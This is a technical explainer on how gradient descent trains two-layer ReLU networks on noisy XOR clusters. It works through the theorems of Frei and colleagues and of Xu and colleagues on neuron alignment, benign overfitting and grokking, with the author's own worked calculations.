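The second gap concerns the neurons outside the four sets, whose starting weights had almost no component along their own axis. Neither condition restricts them, so they could point anywhere. Lemma 4.6 limits their combined effect through their number and length:

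|f_rest(x)| ≤ √(share of neurons outside the sets) × ‖W‖_F × ‖x‖.

If ‖W‖_F ≤ 1, ‖x‖ ≤ 2, and the neurons in the sets achieve a margin of 1/C_f, the remaining neurons can remove at most half of that margin as long as they make up no more than 1/(16C_f²) of the network. The lemma holds whatever their directions, so a few of them may be as contaminated as the μ1 + 100μ2 neurons.

The fraction of neurons that can point anywhere depends heavily on the margin. An ideal network scaled to ‖W‖_F = 1 has a margin of ¼, and the lemma would allow about one neuron in 256 to point anywhere. With the margin of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ from Lemma 4.9, it would allow about one in 15 billion (own calculation), so every neuron in a network of ordinary size would have to be in one of the four sets.

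### What the constants mean

The 500-neuron network that Frei and colleagues trained as an illustration falls far outside the range that their proof covers:

| Quantity | Needed for the bounds above (own arithmetic) | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Step size α | at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05 |
| Training steps | at least 11,350, set by 1/(4α) | 3,000 |
| Typical distance from the cluster mean, σ√d | at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 |
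| Share of flipped labels | at most 0.14% | 15% |

With α = 0.05, the theorem's stopping rule would end training at step 6. The network still learned a nearly ideal boundary.

The full theorem requires more extreme values. It uses one constant C in several assumptions, including those on network width and step size. C must exceed 5 × 10²² to make the share of neurons outside the four sets small enough. That implies more than 10²² neurons, a step size below about 4 × 10⁻¹² and about 60 billion steps (own arithmetic).

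These numbers combine several worst cases, so they are not training advice and do not mark the point at which a network starts to fail. For example, the proof allows g_i to fall to 0.068, but the outputs stay so close to zero that g_i is actually about ½. With no label noise, no spread and g_i = ½, the own-class component grows by α|a_j|/8 per step, 59 times as fast as the lemma guarantees. Under these conditions, the margin would be positive after roughly 50 steps for any α below about 0.005, even if every negative neuron reached its full allowance of 3α|a_j| (own calculation).

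The scaling does carry over. The required number of steps stays constant as the dimension and the number of examples grow, and the opposite-class component allowed shrinks in proportion to the step size. The proof gives no reason to expect an error at a step size of 0.05, but it doesn't rule one out.

### Networks that succeed with a neuron on the wrong axis

The balance inequality shows that near-orthogonality is not strictly necessary. Whether training ever finds networks without it is a separate matter, and Theiss and colleagues provide a useful test. They trained 1,000 ReLU networks with only two neurons each on the four XOR points (±1, ±1). Of these, 296 reached a loss below 10⁻¹², and a clustering of their weights produced six types of solution. The directions below come from the published weights, translated into the terms used here, with label +1 for inputs of opposite sign:

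| Solution type | Successful runs | Positive neurons | Negative neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83 | two, along +μ1 and −μ1 | none |
| 5 | 88 | none | two, along +μ2 and −μ2 |
| 1 and 3 | 57 | one, on the μ1 axis | one, on the μ1 axis |
| 4 and 6 | 68 | one, on the μ2 axis | one, on the μ2 axis |

In types 2 and 5, both neurons are exactly orthogonal to the opposite class. In the other four types, which account for 125 of the 296 successful runs (42%), one of the two neurons lies entirely along the opposite class's axis and has zero own-class component.

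These networks differ from the one that Frei and colleagues study in an important way: they have biases. Each neuron adds a trainable constant to its input before the ReLU, and the network adds another constant to its output. Type 1 computes

f(x) = 2φ(u) − φ(u + √2) + 1/√2,

where u is the input's coordinate along the μ1 axis. The four points are at a distance of √2 from the centre, so the outputs are as follows (own calculation):

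| Input | u | Positive neuron | Negative neuron | Output bias | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive point, +μ1 side | 1.41 | 2.83 | −2.83 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Positive point, −μ1 side | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both negative points | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The negative neuron's weights are orthogonal to both negative points, so only its bias activates it there. At the positive point on the +μ1 side, it completely cancels the positive neuron, and the network predicts the correct label only because of the output bias.

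Without biases, the smallest network that can solve the task has four neurons (own calculation). One positive neuron must be active at +μ1 and another at −μ1, because a neuron's inner products with these two inputs have opposite signs. The same holds for the negative neurons at ±μ2. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) reports the same count for a bias-free ReLU network studied by Jarvis and colleagues (2025). Their version of XOR has a third coordinate that can separate the classes by itself. A solution that relies on this coordinate needs two effective neurons, and one that ignores it needs four, each tuned to a single input.

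The six types therefore do not contradict the proof of Frei and colleagues. In a bias-free network, a neuron that lies entirely along the opposite class's axis outputs zero at its own class's cluster means. At the means, it can therefore only push the output the wrong way, and the other neurons have to outweigh it. Theiss and colleagues also point out that the list of types is not complete, because another optimiser, learning rate or random start might lead to other two-neuron solutions.

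## How does gradient descent remove the opposite-class component?

In the bias-free network of Frei and colleagues, a positive neuron's random starting weights are no more likely to point towards ±μ1 than ±μ2. The first step of gradient descent increases the components along both axes by equal amounts on average. From the second step, examples from the neuron's own cluster keep increasing its own-class component, while examples of the other class push the opposite-class component back towards zero once it is large enough to activate the neuron on those examples.

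### What random weights provide

By chance, a neuron has a cosine of about 1/√d with each cluster mean. Suppose a neuron is in J₊₁, J₋₁, J₊₂ or J₋₂ only if its cosine with its cluster mean is at least 1/(3C₀√d), where C₀ is any constant above 1. Lemma 4.2 shows that if the network is wide enough, each set contains at least (1 − 1/C₀)²/4 of all neurons with high probability. With C₀ = 10, the four sets together contain at least 81% of the neurons.

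A cosine of 1/√d is only 0.01 when d is 10,000. It is still useful, because the examples also spread very little along any single direction. What counts is the ratio of the cosine to σ, which is 1/(σ√d) for a typical neuron, so the dimension matters only through σ√d. For Gaussian clusters and a neuron with a cosine of exactly 1/√d with +μ1, the shares are as follows (own calculation):

| Typical distance from the mean, σ√d | Share of the +μ1 cluster that switches the neuron on | Share of the −μ1 cluster that does |
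|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.2 | practically all | practically none |

When clusters are tight, most neurons therefore respond to nearly all of one cluster and nearly none of its mirror image before training. Only the neurons with the weakest starting cosines break the alignment condition.

Lemma 4.4 covers these weak neurons too. It guarantees that a neuron in J₊₁ is on for at least n/C₂ more clean examples around +μ1 than around −μ1, where C₂ is a fixed constant. The proof requires only a cosine of σ/9. For Gaussian clusters with 1,000 clean examples each, a neuron with that cosine is on for about 544 examples around +μ1 and 456 around −μ1 (own calculation), which is enough of a difference for the first step.

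### The first step amplifies both components

The first step changes a neuron's component along μ1 by about (α a_j / 2n)(N₊₁ − N₋₁), where N₊₁ and N₋₁ are again the label sums over the examples around +μ1 and −μ1 that switch the neuron on. For a neuron in J₊₁, Lemma 4.10 bounds this change from below:

1. By Lemma 4.4, the clean examples contribute at least n/C₂ to N₊₁ − N₋₁. Flipped labels can cancel at most half of this lead, so the difference is at least n/(2C₂).
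2. The own-class component therefore grows by at least α|a_j|/(4C₂), less some small errors. The errors come from the spread of the examples and from the network's starting output, which is not exactly zero. They take away at most half, which leaves α|a_j|/(8C₂).
3. The whole weight vector is at most 2α|a_j| long after the step, so its cosine with μ1 is at least 1/(16C₂).
4. Every training example lies much closer to its cluster mean than this cosine requires, so the neuron is on for all examples around +μ1 and off for all examples around −μ1.

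The final cosine does not depend on d, whereas the starting cosine shrank like 1/√d. Gradient descent strengthens the weak directions that neurons have by chance, which Frei and colleagues call "random feature amplification." The cosine jumps because the step lies almost entirely in the plane of μ1 and μ2. The remainder w_rest, which made up nearly all of the starting vector, stays about as small as it was.

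The step must be large relative to the starting weights, but need not be large in absolute terms. If the starting weights were much longer than the step, one step would barely turn the neuron. The theorem's assumptions make α|a_j| at least C^{3/2}/2 times the typical starting length, where C is the theorem's large constant (own calculation).

The same amplification acts along μ2. As in the invented example in the first section, a positive neuron that starts with a slight lean towards +μ2 has a component along −μ2 after the step. Its own class strengthens its initial lean along μ1 and the other class reverses its initial lean along μ2, but the resulting components are typically the same size. With equal clusters and no label noise, equal numbers of positive neurons end the step closer to the μ1 axis and closer to the μ2 axis (own calculation).

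Xu and colleagues saw this in networks trained on noisier clusters. They pooled the positive neurons from 100 runs and compared their inner products with μ1 and with μ2. The two distributions were nearly the same after one step, but later in training the neurons aligned much more strongly with ±μ1.

One gradient step is therefore enough to learn features but not to sort them by class. A later paper, *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026), finds a related limit in networks whose width, sample size and input dimension grow in proportion. In these networks, the first update captures only a single direction, and a second step that reuses the same examples can capture directions the first one misses.

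### Following one neuron step by step

A simplified case shows how the later steps separate the components (own calculation). In it, every example equals its cluster mean, the clusters are the same size, and no labels are flipped. The network is very wide, its starting weights are tiny, and every loss weight g_i stays at ½.

Each cluster that switches a neuron on then moves it by the same amount. The cluster contains n/4 examples, each with weight ½, so the move is α|a|/8 along the cluster mean. In units of α|a|/8, a positive neuron that starts with a slight lean towards +μ1 and +μ2 develops as follows:

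| Step | Clusters that switch the neuron on | Change along (μ1, μ2) | Weights after the step | Angle from the μ1 axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +μ1 and +μ2 | (+1, −1) | (1, −1) | 45° |
| 2 | +μ1 and −μ2 | (+1, +1) | (2, 0) | 0° |
| 3 | +μ1 and +μ2 | (+1, −1) | (3, −1) | 18° |
| 4 | +μ1 and −μ2 | (+1, +1) | (4, 0) | 0° |

After the first step, the neuron points partly towards −μ2, so the examples at −μ2 activate it. These examples have label −1, so the second step moves a positive neuron away from them, back towards +μ2. This cancels the component added by the first step and leaves only the tiny initial component towards +μ2. That component is just enough to activate the neuron at +μ2, so the cycle repeats.

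The own-class component gains one unit at every step, while the opposite-class component alternates between −1 and 0. After 101 steps the weights are (101, −1), and the neuron is 0.6 degrees from its axis. Negative neurons follow the same pattern with the axes swapped.

To get the network's output at +μ1, we add up the neurons that are on there. They are a quarter of all neurons, all positive, with the own-class component, and up to another quarter, all negative, with the opposite-class component. The margin at each cluster mean is therefore

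margin = (α/32) × (own-class component − size of opposite-class component),

with both components in the units of the table. After steps 1 to 4 the margin is 0, α/16, α/16 and α/8.

After the first step, the network outputs zero for every input, not just for the cluster means. The positive neurons are then split equally among four directions, (1, −1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). The negative neurons are split the same way, so the two groups' contributions to the output cancel.

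Xu and colleagues derive a formula for the output of a very wide network after one step, and it gives the same answer:

f(x) ≈ (α/8n) ⟨Σ_i y_i x_i, x⟩.

When the clusters are balanced, the sum is zero because the examples at +μ1 cancel those at −μ1, and likewise for ±μ2. With 110 examples at +μ1, 90 at −μ1 and 100 at each of ±μ2, the output is (α/160)⟨μ1, x⟩ (own calculation), a linear classifier that is correct at +μ1, wrong at −μ1 and undecided at ±μ2. After one step, such a network has strong features but does not combine them usefully.

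Training in the theorem ends at step T = 1 + 1/(4α). At that step, the margin in the simplified network is about 1/128 and every loss weight is still about 0.498, so treating the weights as ½ was reasonable. The opposite-class component has never exceeded one unit, α|a|/8, which is 1/24 of the 3α|a| limit for almost-orthogonality.

### The correction can overshoot

The alternation between −1 and 0 is neat because the neuron is either fully on or fully off for each cluster from the start. The neuron drawn in the first section responded to only part of each cluster, and its first step took it to (0.2, −0.1) in the same units. If the clusters are tight enough that it is fully on or fully off for each one after that, its next steps take it to (1.2, 0.9), (2.2, −0.1) and (3.2, 0.9). Its tilt changes from 27 degrees to 37, then to 3 and 16 (own calculation).

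So the second step makes this neuron worse. The push has a fixed size, and it overshoots when the opposite-class component is smaller than the push. The component's absolute size stays bounded but does not shrink steadily towards zero. It matters less and less because the own-class component keeps growing.

When the clusters have some spread, the push becomes gentler near zero. A neuron that is almost orthogonal to μ2 is on for about half of the examples around +μ2 and about half of those around −μ2, and their pushes nearly cancel. For Gaussian clusters, writing v for ⟨w, μ2⟩ and Φ for the normal distribution function, the average change in v per step is

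−(α|a|/8) × [2Φ(v/(σ‖w‖)) − 1],

again with loss weights of ½ and no label noise (own calculation). When v is small, this is proportional to v. At σ = 0.14, a neuron 10 units long loses about 56% of a small opposite-class component in one step, and a neuron 50 units long loses about 11%. In such clusters the back-and-forth soon gives way to a smooth decline. Braun and Imaizumi also find an early push proportional to the component, in a network that trains both layers on data without separate clusters.

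### Why the component stays within its limit

The direction of the push does not depend on these simplifications. Suppose a positive neuron has a component v along μ2 large enough to outweigh the spread of the examples.

If v is positive, the neuron is on for all examples around +μ2 and off for all those around −μ2. The clean examples around +μ2 have label −1, so they move the neuron away from +μ2 and v falls. If v is negative, the examples around −μ2 switch the neuron on and move it away from −μ2, so v rises. The examples around +μ1, which drive the neuron's growth, hardly affect v because μ1 and μ2 are orthogonal.

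Lemma 4.11 turns this into a bound that holds at every step from 1 to 1/(4α). The proof is by induction. After the first step the whole weight vector is at most 2α|a_j| long, so |v| is below 3α|a_j|. Now suppose that |v| ≤ 3α|a_j| at some later step and that neuron alignment has held so far. A single step can change v by at most 2α|a_j|, which leaves three cases:

| Component v before the step | What the step does | Where v can be afterwards |
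|---|---|---|
| At least α\|a_j\| | Lowers v | Between −α\|a_j\| and its old value |
| At most −α\|a_j\| | Raises v | Between its old value and α\|a_j\| |
| Between −α\|a_j\| and α\|a_j\| | May move v either way | Between −3α\|a_j\| and 3α\|a_j\| |

In every case |v| is still at most 3α|a_j|. The 3 in the condition is the sum of 1, the size at which the push becomes reliable, and 2, the most one step can add.

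The push reliably acts on components of size α|a_j| or more because training is short. Up to step 1/(4α), a neuron's weight vector has length at most |a_j|/2, so a component of size α|a_j| gives the neuron a cosine with μ2 of at least 1/(2√C). The examples lie within C₁/C of their means. For a large enough C, this spread is small compared with the cosine, and the neuron responds to every example in one cluster of the other class. The theorem also needs a minimum step size because, if α were too small, the spread of the examples could outweigh a component of size α|a_j|.

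The induction also proves neuron alignment. At every step, the own-class component grows by at least a fixed fraction of the maximum possible growth of the whole weight vector, so the cosine between the weight vector and the mean of the neuron's own class never falls to zero.

Frei and colleagues guarantee only a weak push. Before subtracting the effects of label noise and spread, their lower bound is α|a_j|e⁻²/32, or about 0.004α|a_j|. The push in the simplified network is 0.125α|a_j|, roughly 30 times as strong.

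### What can weaken the push

The correction relies on examples from both clusters of the other class. Suppose the training data contain no examples around −μ2 but equal numbers from the other three clusters. After the first step, half of the positive neurons in the simplified network point partly towards −μ2. No training example there activates them, so their component along −μ2 never changes. No negative neuron learns to respond to −μ2 either. The output at −μ2 therefore stays at α/24, and the network wrongly labels that cluster +1 (own calculation).

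Label noise weakens the push because a flipped example pulls the neuron in the wrong direction. While all loss weights are equal, flipping a fraction η of the labels in every cluster multiplies the push by 1 − 2η, so 70% of it remains at 15% noise. The theorem also allows an adversary to choose which labels to flip, and concentrating the flips in one cluster weakens the push from that cluster more. Flipping half of the labels around +μ2, which is 12.5% of all labels, cancels that cluster's push (own calculation).

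The examples must also still have a noticeable loss. At a margin of 10, an example's loss weight is only about 0.00005, so it contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Label noise weakens the gradient further. When the network gives clean examples a margin of M, it gives flipped examples in the same cluster a margin of about −M, so the flipped examples' loss weights rise as the clean examples' loss weights fall. The two groups' contributions cancel when M = log((1 − η)/η), which is about 1.7 at a noise rate of η = 15% (own calculation).

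Frei and colleagues avoid this problem by stopping training early, while every loss weight is still at least 0.068. If the share of flipped labels is small enough, the clean examples then always outweigh the flipped ones. The proof does not cover longer training, in which a network may begin to fit the flipped labels.

Finally, the opposite-class component has to influence whether the neuron is on. For data with a shortcut feature, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive that the push is proportional to the probability that the rest of the neuron's input, including the part from the shortcut, is no larger than the part from the opposite-class component. When the shortcut dominates, the neuron tends to be on for examples from both opposite clusters or for neither, and in either case the corrective push largely disappears.

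### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 3.1 combines these lemmas. The clusters may have any log-concave distribution, a family that includes the Gaussian, with mean zero around their centres and the same variance σ² in every direction. For a large enough constant C and a chosen failure probability δ below ½, the theorem assumes the following:

| Quantity | Assumption | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
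| Dimension d | At least C log²(n/δ) and C log(m/δ) | Keeps lengths close to their typical values |
| Variance σ² | At most 1/(C²d) | Makes the clusters tight |
| Number of examples n | At least C log(m/δ) | Gives each cluster nearly a quarter of the data |
| Noise rate η | At most 1/C | Lets the clean labels dominate |
| Number of neurons m | At least C log(1/δ) | Fills all four sets of neurons |
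| Starting variance of each weight | Above 0 and at most 1/(C⁴md) | Lets the first step outweigh the random start |
| Step size α | Between 1/(2√C) and 1/√C | Makes the first step large but keeps training stable |

Under these assumptions, gradient descent runs for T = 1 + 1/(4α) steps. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the trained network predicts the true label of every training example, including those whose labels were flipped. On new data, the probability that its prediction differs from the observed label is at most

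η + C√(log(1/δ)/n).

The observed labels of new examples are also noisy, so even a classifier that always predicts the true label disagrees with a fraction η of them. The second term is the possible excess error above η, and it halves when the number of examples quadruples.

The bound on the excess does not include the dimension d, whereas earlier bounds for feature learning on XOR data with ±1 coordinates grow like √(d/n). Frei and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher signal-to-noise ratio of their data, which varies far more along μ1 and μ2 than in any other direction because of where the cluster means lie.

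The proof extends the result from training examples to new ones using the margin and the size of the weights. A network with small weights can't fit arbitrary labels with a large margin, so one that achieves a margin on many examples must also do well on new ones. However, the proof guarantees a margin of only 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ for the full network, which contributes a term of 4 / (margin × √n) to the error bound. This term falls below 1% only when n exceeds about 2 × 10¹⁵ (own arithmetic). The bound therefore can't usefully predict the error for a data set of ordinary size, but it does establish the mechanism and how the error scales.

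Far fewer examples can be enough. Frei and colleagues trained a 500-neuron network on 5,000 examples, and it learned a boundary that separated the four clusters.

The random initial weights in this experiment were large compared with the training step. A typical starting component along μ2 was about 0.18|a_j|, above the limit of 3α|a_j| = 0.15|a_j|, and about 40% of the positive neurons initially violated the almost-orthogonality condition. Label noise reduced the corrective push to about 0.0044|a_j| per step, so removing a typical starting component took roughly 40 of the 3,000 steps (own calculation, ignoring the spread and keeping the loss weights at ½). The published plot confirms the outcome, but it shows only the decision boundary, not how the neurons changed during training.

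### Why training does not settle at μ1 + 100μ2

In this setting, gradient descent neither stays at the contaminated network from the counterexample nor produces it from small weights. A neuron can still point in such a direction briefly. For example, an unlucky first step can leave a positive neuron at (0.01, −1), which is proportional to μ1 − 100μ2. If the clusters are very tight, the neuron is then active on every point in the +μ1 and −μ2 clusters, and the next step of the simplified network moves it to (1.01, 0), removing its 89-degree tilt away from μ1 in one update (own calculation).

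For training with infinitely small steps, there is a general way to find the directions in which neurons settle. With very small starting weights, neurons turn long before they grow, as Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, prove for networks with one hidden layer. They turn towards a few "extremal" directions, which are the critical points of a function G that depends only on the data and the neuron's direction. Positive neurons climb towards local maxima of G and negative neurons descend towards local minima. For examples exactly on the four cluster means, the function is (own calculation)

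G(w) = (|⟨w, μ1⟩| − |⟨w, μ2⟩|)/8, for w of length 1.

Apart from the factor 1/8, this is the ideal classifier applied to the neuron's own weights. In the plane of the cluster means, its maxima are at ±μ1 and its minima at ±μ2. Boursier and Flammarion likewise count four extremal directions for the XOR data that Glasgow studies. In the direction μ1 + 100μ2, the function equals −0.124, close to its minimum of −0.125. Training increases this function for a positive neuron, so a positive neuron there moves away from the minimum.

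The escape time depends on the size of the weights. Suppose training starts from the full counterexample, scaled so that the output is 1 at ±μ1 and 99 at ±μ2. The misclassified examples have loss weights close to 1, the largest possible, and each step lowers the output at ±μ2 by about α/8. Correcting the two negative clusters takes about 800/α steps, or 16,000 at the experiment's step size of 0.05 (own calculation, without label noise or spread). The theorem's training run lasts only about 1/(4α) steps, too few to repair such a network. The theorem relies on tiny starting weights and on corrections that begin while the wrong component is still small.

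## Can a network fit its training data perfectly while its neurons still mix the classes?

A network can fit its training data perfectly while its neurons still mix the classes if the data have enough dimensions. The contaminated networks in the second section misclassify some of their own training examples, so gradient descent has an error to correct. Xu and colleagues study XOR clusters where training errors don't reveal the mixing. After one step, their network fits every training label, including the flipped ones, but correctly classifies only about half of new clean examples. Its positive neurons point as much along μ2 as along μ1. Some steps later, the network classifies almost all new examples correctly and still fits the flipped labels.

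Grokking is a late jump from memorising to generalising. The term dates from 2022 experiments on small transformers doing arithmetic. Benign overfitting means fitting noisy labels without making predictions on new data worse.

### Every example has a direction of its own

Xu and colleagues give the noise variance 1 in each of d directions and the cluster means a common length ‖μ‖. In their experiments, d is 40,000, a network of 1,000 neurons trains on 200 examples with 5% of the labels flipped, and ‖μ‖ is about 35. The noise in one example has a length of about 200, so the mean supplies only 3% of the example's squared length. Typical inner products are as follows (own calculation):

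| Pair of training examples | Inner product |
|---|---|
| An example with itself | 41,250 |
| Two from the same cluster | 1,250, give or take 200 |
| Two from mirror-image clusters | −1,250, give or take 200 |
| Two from different classes | 0, give or take 200 |

Two examples from the same cluster are 88 degrees apart. If a step adds a small multiple of one example to a neuron's weights, the neuron's input on that example changes 33 times as much as its input on another member of the cluster. The network can therefore adjust its answer on one example while barely changing its answers on the rest, which memorising requires. The theory assumes even stronger separation, with the cosine between any two examples at most 2/(Cn²) for a large constant C.

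### After one step the network is a linear classifier

The previous section used a formula for the output of a very wide network after one step. It comes from the following argument by Xu and colleagues:

1. Leaving out the tiny starting weights, neuron j has the weights w_j ≈ (α a_j / 2n) Σ_i s_ij y_i x_i. Here s_ij is 1 if example i switched the neuron on at the start, and 0 otherwise.
2. For an input x, let b_j = Σ_i s_ij y_i ⟨x_i, x⟩. The network's output is then (α/2n) Σ_j a_j φ(a_j b_j).
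3. A positive neuron adds φ(b_j)/m to this last sum, and a negative one adds −φ(−b_j)/m. The sign of a_j is random and independent of the starting weights, so for a given b the average contribution is [φ(b) − φ(−b)]/(2m).
4. For every b, φ(b) − φ(−b) = b, because one of the two terms is always zero. The average contribution is thus b/(2m), and the sum over m neurons approaches half the mean of b_j.
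5. A random neuron is on for any given example with probability ½, so the mean of b_j is ½ Σ_i y_i ⟨x_i, x⟩.

Multiplying the factors gives

f(x) ≈ (α/8n) ⟨Σ_i y_i x_i, x⟩.

The ideal network computes absolute values using φ(v) + φ(−v) = |v|, which requires pairs of neurons with opposite weights and the same output sign. After one step, positive and negative neurons differ only in the sign of their weights, so their outputs combine as φ(b) − φ(−b) = b instead, and the nonlinearity cancels.

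A linear classifier can't beat 50% on these clusters, but it can fit 200 nearly orthogonal examples. Suppose that the label sum around +μ1 exceeds the one around −μ1 by 10, a typical chance imbalance for 200 examples. For examples around ±μ1, the inner product ⟨Σ_i y_i x_i, x⟩ then has these parts (own calculation, leaving out random variation of about 2,900):

| Example | Part from the cluster means | Part from the example's own noise | Total | Prediction |
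|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, around +μ1 | 12,500 | 0 | 12,500 | +1, right |
| New, around −μ1 | −12,500 | 0 | −12,500 | −1, wrong |
| Training, around −μ1, clean label +1 | −12,500 | 40,000 | 27,500 | +1, as labelled |
| Training, around +μ1, flipped label −1 | 12,500 | −40,000 | −27,500 | −1, as labelled |

For a training example, the sum includes a term from the example's own noise, and this term has the same sign as the example's label, whether the label is clean or flipped. A new example has no such term, so its prediction depends on which of two mirror-image clusters happened to have the larger label sum. The same happens around ±μ2, and accuracy on new data is one half.

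The individual neurons also differ from those of Frei and colleagues. With tight clusters, the first step lies almost entirely in the plane of μ1 and μ2. Here about 97% of a neuron's squared length after the step is in w_rest, the part perpendicular to both means, because the training examples are 97% noise (own calculation). The network stores the labels in w_rest. The small part in the plane is equally likely to lean towards either axis, as with tight clusters.

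### How fast the wrong component loses ground

Lemma 4.7 of Xu and colleagues compares two groups of neurons at +μ1. One consists of the positive neurons that start with a clear surplus of active examples around +μ1 over −μ1. The other contains the negative neurons with a clear surplus at either end of that axis, which is nearly all of them. For every step t from 1 to √n:

- the average of ⟨w_j, μ1⟩ over the positive group is at least of order (α‖μ‖²/√m) t;
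- the average of |⟨w_j, μ1⟩| over the negative group is at most of order (α‖μ‖²/√m)(1 + t√(log n / n)).

Dividing the second rate by the first bounds the ratio of wrong to right component by about

1/t + √(log n / n).

With n = 10,000 and all constants set to one, this gives the following values (own calculation):

| Step t | 1/t | √(log n / n) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
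| 50 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

At step 50 the opposite-class component is about a twentieth of the own-class component. More training after that helps little, because the second term doesn't shrink with t.

A simplified case shows where the two terms come from (own calculation). The clusters are equal, no label is flipped, every loss weight is ½, and an example that has already moved a neuron affects the neuron's response to that example more than all the others together. Consider a positive neuron that is on for about half of each cluster, with a slight surplus at +μ1 and +μ2. In units of n/8 examples, and ignoring the chance surplus, it develops like this:

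| Step | Training examples that switch the neuron on | μ1 component afterwards | μ2 component afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half of each cluster | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | All of +μ1, half of −μ1, half of −μ2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | All of +μ1, half of −μ1, half of +μ2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | All of +μ1, half of −μ1 | 3 | 0 |

An example labelled −1 can update this neuron only once, because the update makes the neuron's input on that example so negative that the example never activates it again. After three steps every negative example has made its update, the updates from +μ2 and −μ2 have cancelled, and the μ2 component stops changing. In the tight clusters of the previous section, by contrast, the same examples kept correcting the neuron at alternate steps.

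Once an example labelled +1 activates the neuron, it keeps activating it and contributes to every update of the neuron's weights. The whole +μ1 cluster moves the weights in one direction and half of the −μ1 cluster moves them in the other, for a net gain of n/8 examples per step. Xu and colleagues prove an average surplus of at least n/10 for the corresponding group.

The term that never shrinks comes from flipped labels. A flipped example around ±μ2 has the label +1, so it also pulls a positive neuron at every step. The pulls from the two ends of the axis nearly cancel, but the numbers of flipped examples at +μ2 and −μ2 differ by order √n, and this difference keeps contributing to the opposite-class component throughout training.

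The neuron in the table never satisfies the neuron alignment condition of Frei and colleagues. It stays on for half of the −μ1 training examples, the ones it memorised, but is off for a new example from that cluster. The second section showed that alignment on the training data is not sufficient for good predictions, and here it is not necessary either.

A high cosine isn't necessary either. With d as small as the theory allows and the theory's constants set to one, the neuron's cosine with +μ1 levels off at about 0.2/√n, or 0.002 for 10,000 examples (own calculation). Nearly all of the neuron's length comes from memorised noise. The network still generalises because a new example's noise overlaps little with the memorised noise, and because the neuron's own-class component is much larger than its opposite-class component.

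### What the theorem guarantees, and for how long

Theorem 3.1 of Xu and colleagues assumes a small enough noise rate, a small step size, much smaller starting weights, and at least about n^0.02 neurons. It also needs ‖μ‖² ≥ C n^0.51 √d and d ≥ C n² ‖μ‖². With probability approaching one as n and m grow, three things then hold:

- From step 1 to step √n, the network gives every training example its observed label.
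- At step 1, its error on clean test data is within a vanishing margin of 50%.
- From step C n^0.01 to step √n, its error on clean test data is at most exp(−Ω(n^2.01)), where Ω hides a positive constant factor.

The factor n^0.01 is about 1.1 for 10,000 examples, so the number of steps to wait is effectively constant. The required dimension grows much faster with n. Combining the conditions on ‖μ‖ and d gives d ≥ n^5.02, even with C set to one. For 200 examples, that is about 3.6 × 10¹¹ dimensions, compared with 40,000 in the experiments (own arithmetic).

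Within those limits, "fitting" the labels means getting the signs right. The step size is at most 1/(Cnd), so after t steps no training margin exceeds about t/(2Cn²). For n = 10,000 and t = 100, this is at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the average loss still equals its starting value, 0.693147, to six decimal places (own calculation), so both the memorising and the recovery happen before the loss changes noticeably.

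This also helps explain the upper time limit. The proof needs the largest and smallest loss weights g_i to stay almost equal, so that flipped examples don't gain an outsized influence on the features. Xu and colleagues prove this up to step √n and leave longer training open. They note that earlier proofs for other data only needed the ratio of the largest to the smallest weight to stay below a constant, but the XOR dynamics require a tighter bound.

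The experiments support the mechanism in dimensions far outside the range the theorem covers. Over 100 runs, the median network fitted its training data first and generalised later. The histograms of the positive neurons' components along μ1 and μ2 matched at first and separated as test accuracy rose. When Xu and colleagues repeated the runs with a step size 10,000 times smaller, fitting and generalisation both came later, and the histograms again matched until the network generalised. The change in the neurons therefore accompanies generalisation rather than occurring at a fixed step, though we can't tell from the histograms alone which causes the other.

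### Memorising is safer in high dimension

Frei and colleagues stop training before the network can fit the flipped labels, but they also ran an experiment past that point. They trained a network of 400 neurons with 15% of the labels flipped and a within-cluster variance of d^−1.2. When examples far outnumbered dimensions, test accuracy fell once the network began to fit the flipped labels. But when dimensions far outnumbered examples, test accuracy stayed at 85% even after the network had fitted them all. The test labels were noisy too, so 85% is the best possible score.

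A plausible reason is that when the network changes its output to fit a flipped example, in low dimension the change also covers clean examples close by. In d dimensions, the noise of a new example typically overlaps with the noise of a memorised one by about 1/√d of the memorised noise's overlap with itself. This is 1% in 10,000 dimensions and 32% in ten (own calculation).

High dimension alone does not make the network pass through 50% accuracy. Even at d = 10,000, the clusters in this experiment are so tight that two examples from the same cluster have a cosine of about 0.86 (own calculation). Their shared mean dominates the first steps, so the network learns the clusters first and memorises the exceptions later. In the setting of Xu and colleagues, each example's own noise dominates, so the network memorises first and learns the clusters later. Xu and colleagues attribute this difference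 to the cluster means being longer relative to the noise in the work of Frei and colleagues.

*Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, by Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), shows that low dimension need not be harmful. With enough data and neurons, the excess error becomes small and stays small as training continues. The result assumes, however, that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and that the network starts with special neurons, each active only on a small cap of the sphere. These neurons fit the noise with narrow spikes, while the rest of the network learns the smooth part. An ordinary random initialization on XOR clusters does not set aside separate neurons to fit the noise.

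### Longer training on XOR clusters

Later work has reproduced the delay and found ways to shorten it. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained both layers of a 2,048-neuron network with weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. The data were 400 XOR examples in 80,000 dimensions, with no flipped labels. The network fitted the training data by epoch 5 but began to generalise around epoch 80.

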